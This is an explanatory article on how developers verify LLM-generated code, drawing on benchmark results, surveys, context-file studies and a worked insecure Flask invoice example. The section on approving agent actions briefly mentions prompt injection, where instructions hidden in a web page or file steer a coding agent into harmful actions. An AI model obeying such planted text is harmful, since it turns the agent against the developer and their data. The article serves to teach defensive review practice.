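# How developers check code written by large language models

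## What coding models produce and what can be wrong with it

Developers now hand much of their programming to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In organisations that have adopted such tools, AI writes roughly half of the code in their projects, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The code almost always compiles, meaning that the computer accepts it as a valid program, but developers still have to check whether it does what they wanted and whether it also does anything harmful. They use methods that predate language models, such as tests, automatic scanners and review by a colleague, and add new ones that work on the model's instructions before it writes any code.

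### How a model writes a program

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the program is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different programs. The probabilities come from training on a large amount of existing text, including public code that contains faults, and from later training that rewards good answers.

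Code generation starts with the prompt, which is the developer's request, and the context, which is everything else the model receives, such as project files, documentation and the team's conventions. Beyond these, the model has only its training to work from. A company may have a rule that customers can see only their own invoices, but the rule has no effect on the code if it is in a document that nobody supplied.

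A coding assistant is any tool that uses a language model to write or change code. The simplest ones complete code in the developer's editor by proposing the rest of a line or function, and the developer accepts the proposal or keeps typing. A coding agent takes a whole task, such as "let customers download their invoices", and works through it in steps. The model's output includes commands to open a file, edit it or run the tests. The tool carries out each command and adds the result to the context for the next step. An agent can therefore find the rule about invoices without anyone pasting it in, if it opens the right file. It can also change a dozen files before a person has read any of them.

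In most teams, the result is then submitted as a pull request, a proposed change that the team checks before merging it into the shared code. Each time someone submits a change, a continuous integration (CI) server automatically builds the program, runs the tests and scans the code. A colleague may also read the change, and either a person or a rule determines whether it is merged.

### Kinds of fault

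The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 provides terms for describing what can be wrong with a program. Four of its nine software quality characteristics matter most for generated code. Functional suitability includes functional correctness, meaning that the program gives the right results. Maintainability is how easily developers can understand and change the code. Performance efficiency is how efficiently the program uses time, memory and other resources. Security is how well it protects data and functions from people who have no right to them.

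Code can produce correct results and still have other faults. A function can return the right total every time and still load a million records to compute it, or repeat twenty lines that already exist elsewhere in the project. Security faults are the easiest to overlook, because an insecure program works normally until someone sends it an input that no ordinary user would send.

Security faults have a more detailed classification, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry describes a type of weakness, not a fault in a particular product. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. Scanners attach these numbers to the problems they find, and researchers use the numbers to sort and count faults.

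### An invoice function with two faults

Take a constructed example, a small web function in Python. A customer of an online shop logs in and clicks on a link, and the function returns the invoice file named in the request:

```python
@app.route("/invoice")
@login_required
def invoice():
    name = request.args["name"]
    return send_file("/srv/invoices/" + name)
```

A customer who asks for `1041.pdf` gets that file, so a test that logs in, requests an invoice and compares the file would pass. The code is also short and easy to read.

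But an attacker with an account can ask for `../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` means "the folder above", so this path leads out of the invoice folder to a system file that lists the accounts on the server. This weakness is called path traversal (CWE-22). The function's other fault takes no skill to exploit. The code doesn't check that an invoice belongs to the user asking for it, so a customer who owns invoice 1041 can change the number in the address to 1042 and receive a stranger's invoice. The `login_required` line confirms only that the visitor has logged in. This fault is called authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639).

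The repairs require different kinds of knowledge. Flask, the web framework used here, has a function called `send_from_directory` that rejects any path leading out of a given folder. A developer can fix the path traversal by using it in place of `send_file`, without knowing anything about the shop. To add the ownership check, the developer has to know where this particular shop records which invoice belongs to whom.

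Real models produce code much like this. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (May 2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal gave seven tools a description of a web function that opens an image named in the address. Google's Gemini joined the name to the folder path without checking it, as in the invoice function. IBM's watsonx used `send_from_directory` instead.

### How often generated code is insecure

The most regular measurements come from Veracode, which sells tools for scanning and repairing code and so has a commercial interest in the results. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not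 mention security. Veracode then checks the result with its own static analyser, a program that looks for faults in source code without running it.

Here, "insecure" means that the company's own analyser raised an alert. Nobody tested the programs by attacking them. Flaws that the analyser misses count as passes, and its false alarms count against the model.

By this measure, the average pass rate was 56% in July 2026, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first among 11 newly tested models, at 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max last, at 50%. Six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. On a test of 80 tasks, that spread is two or three programs, too few to rank these six models. Models built for coding did no better than general ones (51% against 52%). Reasoning models, which work through intermediate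 steps before they answer, did somewhat better than the rest (56% against 51%).

Results differ greatly between weaknesses, which the averages don't show. The four weaknesses Veracode tests are SQL injection, the use of outdated, breakable cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a web page includes text from a user without neutralising it, and a visitor's browser runs that text as a program. In log injection, a program writes unfiltered text from a user to its log, which lets an attacker forge entries. The October figures below come from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a developer's close reading of Veracode's latest update.

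| Weakness | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

*Share of tasks in which Veracode's analyser found no flaw*

Veracode attributes the split to what a programmer must do to avoid each fault. A safe database query follows a recognisable pattern, and a model trained on enough examples will reproduce it. Preventing log injection requires tracing user input through several functions, perhaps several files, to see where it ends up. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit everything in the table. As Vonk points out, the fix for cross-site scripting is also nearly always the same pattern, and modern web frameworks apply it by default, yet models still fail to prevent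 the flaw more than four times in five.

Results also varied by programming language. In July, models passed 63% of the Python tasks but only 30% of the Java ones. Veracode hypothesizes that the public Java code in the training data predates safer practices.

At the end of October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average rose to 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Some of this gain is probably real, but it is hard to say how much. The October update covered 18 models and July's covered 11, so part of the rise may come from stronger models joining the list. The announcement gave the previous high as 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, one point below the new high, on what it described as the same standard 80 tasks.

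Vonk averaged the 18 individual scores and did get 62%, but the four weaknesses in the same update average only 50%. Only one of the four changed noticeably, and its three-point rise would lift an evenly weighted average by less than one point. The July figures have a similar gap. Large models averaged 53% and medium and small ones 51%, so no weighting of the two can produce the reported 56%. This may be because the 56% is an average over more than 100 models since the programme began, as the July press release describes it. If so, the rise from 56% to 62% comes from comparing a running average over several editions with the average of a single one, and doesn't measure progress since July.

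The best models still failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and the pass rate for log injection has hardly changed all year. However, the test has a narrow scope, because Veracode gave the tasks to models without the tools, project files and human review that accompany an agent at work. The other headline figure in Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) is 99.9% for correct syntax, but a program with correct syntax may still compute the wrong thing.

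Measuring how often working code is insecure requires testing the same program for both function and security, as benchmarks such as BaxBench and SusVibes do. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a July 2026 study of this kind, in which Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave 200 tasks to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 24% to 36% of the answers were both correct and free of the flaw the task was designed to provoke, so more than half of the working programs contained the flaw. Checkmarx, an application security company, paid for the study and stated that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

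Morkonda and colleagues found a higher rate of vulnerable code than Veracode did, though they tested older models and used a different measure. They used 81 requests for Python code, each likely to elicit one of twelve common weaknesses without naming it. The requests derive from a 2021 study in which Hammond Pearce and colleagues found about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot, an early completion tool, to be vulnerable. The seven tools in the new comparison included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For six of the tools, between 85% and 90% of the programs had at least one vulnerability, compared with 73% for CodeWhisperer.

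Switching on Flask's debug mode accounts for a good part of this. The researchers counted 995 vulnerabilities in 567 programs. Of these, 381 exposed sensitive information, and 69% of those involved debug mode, which offers a console for inspecting the application and running commands in it. Developers normally use debug mode on their own machines, but it is dangerous on a public server, so the harm depends on whether anyone removes the line before release. CodeWhisperer never switched it on, which probably explains some of its better score.

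The way Morkonda and colleagues identified vulnerabilities also calls for some caution. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses, and the researchers had no suitable queries for three of those. They asked GPT-4o to look for these six instead. GPT-4o, which was also one of the seven models being tested, supplied 436 of the 995 findings. The researchers acknowledge that their count may include false alarms and miss real faults.

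Path traversal, the weakness in the invoice function that lets an attacker reach other files, accounts for 66 of the findings in the Canadian comparison, all from CodeQL. Veracode does not test for it. Neither study measured the missing ownership check, so a model could pass all 80 of Veracode's tasks and still write a function that sends one customer's invoices to another. The nearest category in the Canadian comparison is exposure of sensitive information, and 98% of those cases were either debug mode or error messages that revealed too much.

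## Which checks developers report using

A developer who gets the invoice function from a model can run it, read it, show it to a colleague or merge it without checking. Running it would probably not reveal the missing ownership check, but reading it might. Outsiders can rarely see which of these a developer did, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews.

### A survey of 203 agent users

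In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants over five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. This mostly reached people in North America, so they added participants from elsewhere through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They paid US$6 for each valid response on either channel.

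Of the 583 submissions, the researchers kept 203. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, answered inattentively or otherwise ineligible, including five whose respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed another 251 from the social media channel that were finished in under 13 minutes, because pilot participants had needed a median of 24. Finally, they examined 38 suspicious responses and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

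Such a strict time limit may also have removed some honest people who answered quickly. But it removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results had the same direction in both channels. The sample's makeup is a bigger limitation. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents live in the United States, half use agents every day, and about a third are freelance or independent developers. They are active users who chose to answer a survey about agents, and the researchers don't claim that they represent developers in general.

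| How developers review agent-written code | Share |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect diffs | 56% |
| Focus on understanding the approach behind the change | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or CI | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
| Use another AI tool | 12% |

*Answers from the survey by Wu and colleagues; respondents could choose more than one*

The three most common checks all depend on the developer reading and thinking, but they would not work equally well on the invoice function. Comparing the code with the requirements would expose the missing ownership check if the requirements included the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. Reading a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes, would help less because a diff doesn't mark where a line is missing.

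The 38% figure for tests and CI probably understates how many developers test agent-written code before merging it. The question was about how developers review what an agent has written, and those whose CI server runs tests automatically may not count that as part of their own review.

More than half of the respondents (55%) had trouble reviewing large changes or changes across many files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. So a developer who reports inspecting diffs may have skimmed them without understanding every line.

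Respondents rated how they supervise agents on a scale from close supervision (1) to independent work (5). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, the highest share among 11 activities, compared with 39% for security and compliance work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities explained 2%. Two colleagues on the same project may therefore supervise their agents very differently unless the team agrees on a rule.

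### Approving what an agent does

Reviewing the code covers only part of what an agent does. An agent may also need the developer's permission to take other actions, such as opening a file, installing a package or contacting another service. These actions can do harm that a later code review won't reveal, because a diff shows only changes to the project's files.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add the ownership check to the invoice function. To find out where the shop records who owns an invoice, the agent opens a settings file that also contains the database password. The tool typically sends the file's contents, including the password, to the company that runs the model, and the password could spread further if the agent later contacts another service. Or suppose the agent runs a script to reset the test database, but the settings point to the live one, and the shop loses its invoices.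 In both cases the pull request contains only the correct ownership check, so reviewing it would not reveal the problem. Attackers can also cause such actions by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools (36%).

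The researchers then compared these answers with the same people's code review habits. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance, so the survey provides no evidence that careful code reviewers are also more careful about actions. But with about a hundred people in each group, it could have missed a moderate difference.

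The 61% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes a developer who approves every web search without a close look but reads all other requests closely. The researchers also point out that quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar or harmless. They did not ask about allowlists, settings that let chosen commands run without a request, so some developers who seem careful may have arranged to receive fewer requests. The shares for individual types of action are more informative. One in five developers often approve access to secrets without a close look, which is still a lot.

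Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and grow tired of reviewing requests. The researchers suggest that some developers watch the agent work and interrupt it when necessary, instead of studying each request. That would fit the 57% who said they watch the output and step in, but nobody has tested the idea. Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

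Developers nevertheless reported using an approval step more often than any other safeguard. In the same survey, 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% restrict what the agent can access. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 people by the question-and-answer site for programmers, reported similar results in April, with 60% blocking agents from making system changes without approval and 63% rarely or never letting agents run entirely on their own. But a request for approval protects the developer only if someone reads it. Otherwise, a log of the agent's actions may be the only way to find out later what happened, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit what agents do.

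### Checking habits before agents

Most of these checks are older than coding agents. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024, when ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were the main tools. Almost all read the code first. Many then copied it into their project, ran it and fixed what didn't work. About half also had a colleague review it before merging. Many tested it in some way, and some of them used static analysers or fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of unexpected input to see whether it breaks). Most were checking whether the code did its job. Only some looked specifically for security faults, and one said they didn't check security at all.

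Klemmer and colleagues warn that interviewees may have exaggerated how thoroughly they check. They also suspect that interviewees underreported peer review, which is so routine that people may not think to mention it. This could also explain why a low share of respondents in the 2026 survey reported asking another developer.

Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues interviewed 16 early adopters between March and July 2023 for *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025). The interviewees stressed careful manual review before generated code goes into a product. At that time, developers mostly copied code from a chat window into their project by hand, so a person at least handled each piece. An agent that edits files directly removes that step.

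Later evidence shows more variation between developers. Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided*, surveyed 131 practitioners in 14 countries, all recruited through Prolific. 83% said they use generated code as a reference and modify it, and 36% said they paste it in directly, so some do both. Developers can also modify code without fully checking it, for example by renaming variables and adjusting the layout without noticing that an ownership check is missing. When asked whether they would be comfortable using generated code in production without human validation, 53% of respondents said no, 21% said only for non-critical tasks and 26% said yes.

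The purpose of the code probably explains some of this variation. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they review production code more strictly than code for internal use or experiments. One described tracing the workflow, function calls and parameters before running anything. Another considered testing the main safeguard and trusted manual testing far more than testing by AI. Adjusting the review to the code's purpose makes sense as long as the purpose stays the same, but an internal tool that a company later opens to customers may never have had the stricter review.

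### What the surveys leave open

None of the independent surveys above reports what share of teams run static analysers on generated code, although this is one of the easiest checks to automate. Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for static analysers. Some of Klemmer and colleagues' interviewees mentioned them, but 27 interviews can't show how common their use is. The only remaining sources are companies that sell these tools.

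Sonar, which sells the static analyser SonarQube, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Sonar reports that SonarQube users are 44% less likely than non-users to experience outages caused by AI-generated code. This is a seller's claim about its own product, and it does not show how many teams scan generated code. It is also weak evidence for the product's benefit, because teams that pay for an analyser may be more careful in other ways too, and the comparison relies on what developers remember and choose to report.

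The same survey's best-known result is that only 48% of developers always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it (recording it in the project's history). That figure counts only respondents who completely agreed with a statement that they always do this. Another 27% agreed somewhat, which presumably means they check most of the time, and only 14% disagreed. A headline that three-quarters of developers say they check would have been equally faithful to the data, but less useful to a company that sells checking tools.

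A survey of software professionals in Finland may provide better evidence. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey drew 163 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. It asked which methods respondents use to validate generated code, when they validate it and whether they treat it differently from code written by people. The paper is a registered report, in which researchers publish their plan before they have the results, so it does not yet give the share of respondents who use each method. The sample also has common weaknesses, since the researchers recruited through their own networks, LinkedIn advertisements, mailing lists and chat groups, and only 51 people answered the optional question about differences from human-written code.

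Määttä and colleagues also plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals, partly hoping to learn what counts as careful enough when a deadline is close. This would make the existing surveys easier to interpret. Those surveys rely on self-reports rather than observation of the review itself, so two developers can both report that they review code carefully when one means ten minutes and the other an afternoon.

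### What practitioners look for

Developers and researchers also seem to differ on which faults matter most. In *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 research papers on qualities of generated code other than whether it works. They sorted the papers by quality characteristic, using the ISO/IEC 25010 standard as a guide. Security came first with 34%, followed by performance efficiency (23%), maintainability (17%) and readability (13%).

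They then held two online workshops with 15 people from seven organisations, who put maintainability and readability first. Participants worried less about single faults than about the growing amount of code that someone will have to understand and change years later. At one organisation, whose systems contain parts 10 to 15 years old, maintainability was the main concern, but security also came up repeatedly, especially for C and C++ code.

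The researchers attribute this contrast to academics studying what they can measure. A static analyser can count suspected security faults in isolated code, but no widely accepted tool measures how hard that code will be to change in five years. This explanation seems right as far as it goes, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Readable code is easier to maintain, and readability and maintainability together make up 30% of the literature, nearly as much as security.

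The workshops are also weak evidence about practitioners in general. Three of the 15 participants had co-written the paper, each session opened with a presentation of the literature review, and the discussion followed no fixed set of questions. Both concerns were common in the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, where about 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, and 64% were very or extremely concerned about insecure generated code.

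The workshop participants had no settled way of checking either. One organisation considered putting generated code through the same process as human-written code, which protects quality but uses up some of the time saved, or sharing the checking between people and AI, which is faster but riskier if the people don't watch closely enough. Another had begun to split tasks into smaller steps and to use several models, because small pieces of generated code were usually acceptable while larger systems became hard to read and maintain. Participants at the organisation with the old systems thought the problem began before checking, because the models could not take in enough of a large code base to work well in it.

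## Giving the model the project's context

The ownership check in the invoice function depends on a fact about the shop that a model can't learn from its training, so somebody has to supply it or the tool has to find it.

### From a requirement to a programming task

Software projects usually start from requirements, which state what the software must do for its users. Many teams write them as short user stories, such as "As a customer, I want to download my invoices so that I can do my accounts." In *From Requirements to Code* (2025), Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang interviewed 18 practitioners from 14 companies about how they turn requirements into prompts.

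Several practitioners tried giving a requirement straight to the model and discarded the result. One asked for a command interface to a laboratory multimeter, using the description in the project's catalogue, and never got anything ready to use. So practitioners first break a requirement into programming tasks, which describe how to build something as well as what it should do. They then add the design decisions that the new code must follow, such as the language and libraries, the data formats, the company's infrastructure rules and the existing code around it.

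For the invoice story, one such task might be: "Add a Flask route that takes an invoice's file name, looks up the owner in the `invoices` table and returns the file only to that owner." The user story never mentions other customers, so the developer writing the task has to decide what those customers may see.

The main drawback of providing context is the time it takes the developer. One interviewee objected that a prompt specific enough to get everything right leaves the AI little to do. Others save effort by reusing prompt templates or returning to an old chat that already contains the right background. None of the interviewees documented their prompts, so a colleague who reviews the code later can't see which constraints the model was given. The researchers recruited through their own network, and the interviewees mostly used chat windows and completion tools, not agents. Agents now do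 part of the work of breaking tasks into steps, and Claude Code and Codex both include a tool for listing them, but an agent can't add a business rule it has no access to.

### Attaching, retrieving and searching

The simplest way to supply context is to paste code into the chat or attach a file by hand. This works well as long as the developer knows which file matters. A developer who has forgotten the ownership rule, for example, won't attach the document that contains it.

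Retrieval automates the choice. A typical system works in four steps:

1. **Index.** The tool cuts the project's files into pieces and uses a model to turn each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. **Query.** It turns the developer's request into an embedding in the same way.
3. **Rank.** It scores each piece by how closely its embedding matches that of the request, often using the cosine of the angle between the two. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
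4. **Insert.** It puts the highest-scoring pieces, perhaps ten of them, into the prompt.

Retrieval takes some computing to keep the index current, and the inserted text adds tokens. It fails when the relevant text doesn't resemble the request. The request "Let customers download their invoices" will probably bring up other code that handles invoices and downloads. If a sentence in the privacy policy about access to personal records ranks too low, the model never receives it. An outdated index can also return code that somebody has since deleted or corrected.

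An agent can work without an index by running text searches, opening promising files and following names from one file to the next. Every step takes time and adds tokens. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5 took 54 steps and cost $1.30 per task on average, while Codex with GPT-5.2 took about 12 steps and cost $0.32. An agent may also stop searching too early. Nothing in the insecure invoice function indicates that an ownership rule exists, so once the download works, the agent has little reason to keep looking. If the rule is in a company wiki that the agent can't open, it won't find the rule however long it searches.

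### Context files

A context file saves the agent some of this searching. It is a text file in the project, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions and background for coding agents. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent adds the file's contents to its prompt when a session starts and keeps them there throughout. Developers write the file themselves or have the agent draft it, generally with the `/init` command, which makes the agent inspect the project first. More than 60,000 public projects have a context file.

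Tools load these files differently. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Codex joins the files it finds between the project's top folder and the folder it is working in, while OpenCode adds a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. The versions of Claude Code that McMillan (2026) used for *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* read CLAUDE.md, but read AGENTS.md only if a line in CLAUDE.md imported it. As a result, a correctly worded rule in the project may never reach the model.

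The model also has to process the file in every session, including those that have nothing to do with invoices. The file can become outdated. If a developer renames a database column but leaves the old name in the context file, no compiler will report the mistake, and each later session will start with a false statement. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm this does. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, planned to test a file with an outdated rule but did not run that part of the experiment.

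Even a correct rule may have no effect if the model overlooks it. McMillan summarises earlier research in which models answered questions better when the relevant text was at the start or end of a long input than when it was in the middle. McMillan tested whether context files have the same problem. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two web projects, the file told the agent to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. How often the agent complied did not detectably change with the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the instruction's position, or the presence of a second file that contradicted the instruction.

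Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code. Each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 6% on average, and much of the drop came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. The experiment was also an easy test, because a fixed comment is much easier to add than an ownership check, and 500 lines is short compared with everything an agent reads in a long session.

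### Do context files help agents finish tasks?

Gloaguen and colleagues built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had added context files. They also used SWE-bench Lite, an established set of 300 tasks from popular Python projects without such files. In both benchmarks, the agent gets a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code. Tests that the agent can't see then determine whether it succeeded. Four agents tried every task without a context file and with one that an agent had generated using its recommended command. On the new benchmark, they also tried each task with the developers' own file.

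| Agent and model | No file | Machine-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

*Share of the 138 tasks solved, as measured by Gloaguen and colleagues*

Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, but about one in five such experiments would show a difference this large even if the files had no effect (p = 0.21). Most of the gain came from Qwen, the weakest of the four models. The other three gained only half a point on average. Machine-written files lowered the average success rate by about 2 points on these tasks and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was statistically significant.

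Machine-written files raised the cost of running the models by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. For developer-written files, the paper reports a rise of "at most 19%", but its cost figures suggest that 19% is the average over the four agents. For GPT-5.2, the cost rose 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains much of the extra cost. But the files lacked new information. Many contained an overview of the project, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant code sooner. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation, machine-written files raised success by 2.7% on average, so one may be worth having in a project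 with little other documentation.

The context files also had less to add in this experiment than they might in everyday work. To make the tests fair, the researchers had a model rewrite each task as a precise description, with exact specifications for new features. When they rewrote the SWE-bench tasks in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without any context file rose from 57% to 71%, and Qwen's from 30% to 47%. The rewriting model had seen the correct solution and was told not to give it away, but some help may have leaked through. Even so, this gain is several times larger than the average gain from the context files, which supports the interviewees' habit of turning a requirement into a precise task before generating code.

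*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study from July 2026, tested newer models on tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent tried each task three times with no context, three times with the whole context file in its prompt and three times with wiki pages it could open when needed, for a total of 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs under the three conditions, and Codex passed 59%, 57% and 53%. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, though with so few tasks the study could have missed even a large effect.

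Khatri then examined runs that had failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the project. In one task, for example, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's version only tried again after a failure. The line between skill and knowledge is less clear than Khatri suggests, because a team that always renews tokens early could say so in one sentence of its context file. Both agents still failed this task and another near miss when Khatri reran them with the projects' existing context files. Khatri leaves open whether a line written specifically for the task would have helped them pass.

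The files did seem to change how Claude Code worked on one project, a compiler called opshin, whose file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, the agent ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt it did so 2.4 times, and with the wiki page 1.7 times, and its working time fell by about a quarter. These results come from a handful of tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned in advance, and Codex showed no such saving. The warning might help where a general overview doesn't because an agent can list the project's folders in seconds but would otherwise have to run the tests to learn how slow they are.

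### Why the results on efficiency differ

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, reported a clearer benefit. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The file cut the median running time by 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of output tokens by 17%.

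This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 20% cost increase that Gloaguen and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. The price of a run also depends on the text the model reads, and the median total token count in Lulla and colleagues' experiment barely changed. The tasks differed too. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, where finding the right place to edit may be much of the work. They also kept only projects whose context file covered conventions, architecture and a project description.

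Mean total tokens fell by 10% in Lulla's runs, but Codex with a closely related model became more expensive in Gloaguen's. The choice of agent can't explain much of this difference, because Gloaguen's team ran four agents, two of them versions of Codex. Khatri suggests that the two teams' tasks suited different agents, but treats one team as having used Codex and the other Claude. Task size and the selection of projects seem likelier causes, though nobody has yet run both sets of tasks under the same conditions.

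It is also unclear whether the time saved was a benefit. Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 outputs to make sure they were serious attempts, but did not test whether the code was correct. The agents may have finished sooner because they became familiar with the project faster, or because they tested less.

### Security rules in context files

None of these three studies measured whether context makes code more secure or closer to a team's conventions. Hidden tests check that a function does its job, so a function that sends any invoice to any customer would pass most of them.

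Context files contain little about security. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of them and found test procedures in 76%, architecture in 68% and security in 15%. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) counted individual instructions. Of 6,552 whose effect should be visible in the code or its commit records, 99 (1.5%) concerned security. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) used a broader definition and found rules that a classifier considered security-related in 201 of 481 sampled CLAUDE.md files (42%). Many of those rules limit what the agent itself may do, such as by forbidding it to push code without permission, and don't affect the security of the code it writes.

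Voria and colleagues also compared instructions with 6,541 real commits by agents. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed many of them either consistently or never. This is partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their score could only be 0% or 100%.

Most security rules also depend solely on the model to read and follow them. Yan found that Claude Code has a built-in control for only 4% to 16% of security rules, depending on how closely the control must match the rule. A permission setting can block a named command, but it can't detect a password in a log message or check whether a function compares the invoice's owner with the person requesting it. A test or a reviewer therefore has to enforce the ownership rule.

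There is little direct evidence on whether a security rule in a context file changes the code. Dhuri gave four agents a page of rules and found no real bugs of the kinds checked, with or without it, so the experiment could not have shown a benefit. It did suggest that rules can do harm, since two that conflicted on these tasks cut Codex's score on hidden tests from 99% to 68%. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tried files that discouraged defensive checks, and the share of secure programs changed by −8 to +6 points with no consistent pattern. With 36 tasks run once each, the study could have missed a real effect. Their advice to review context files like code is sensible either way.

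### Existing code as context

The evidence is stronger for another kind of context, the code already in the project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, had agents fill in a missing piece of code in real C and C++ projects. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project had a safety check. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to crash a vulnerable version. Averaged over five models, the agents produced secure code 35 percentage points less often when the similar code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 91% to 42%.

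In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web service alongside finished services that it did not depend on. The gap between secure and insecure neighbouring services was much smaller, at about 8 points, probably because the agents had less need to read the other code. But this setting is closer to the shop's, and path traversal was among the weaknesses that spread most.

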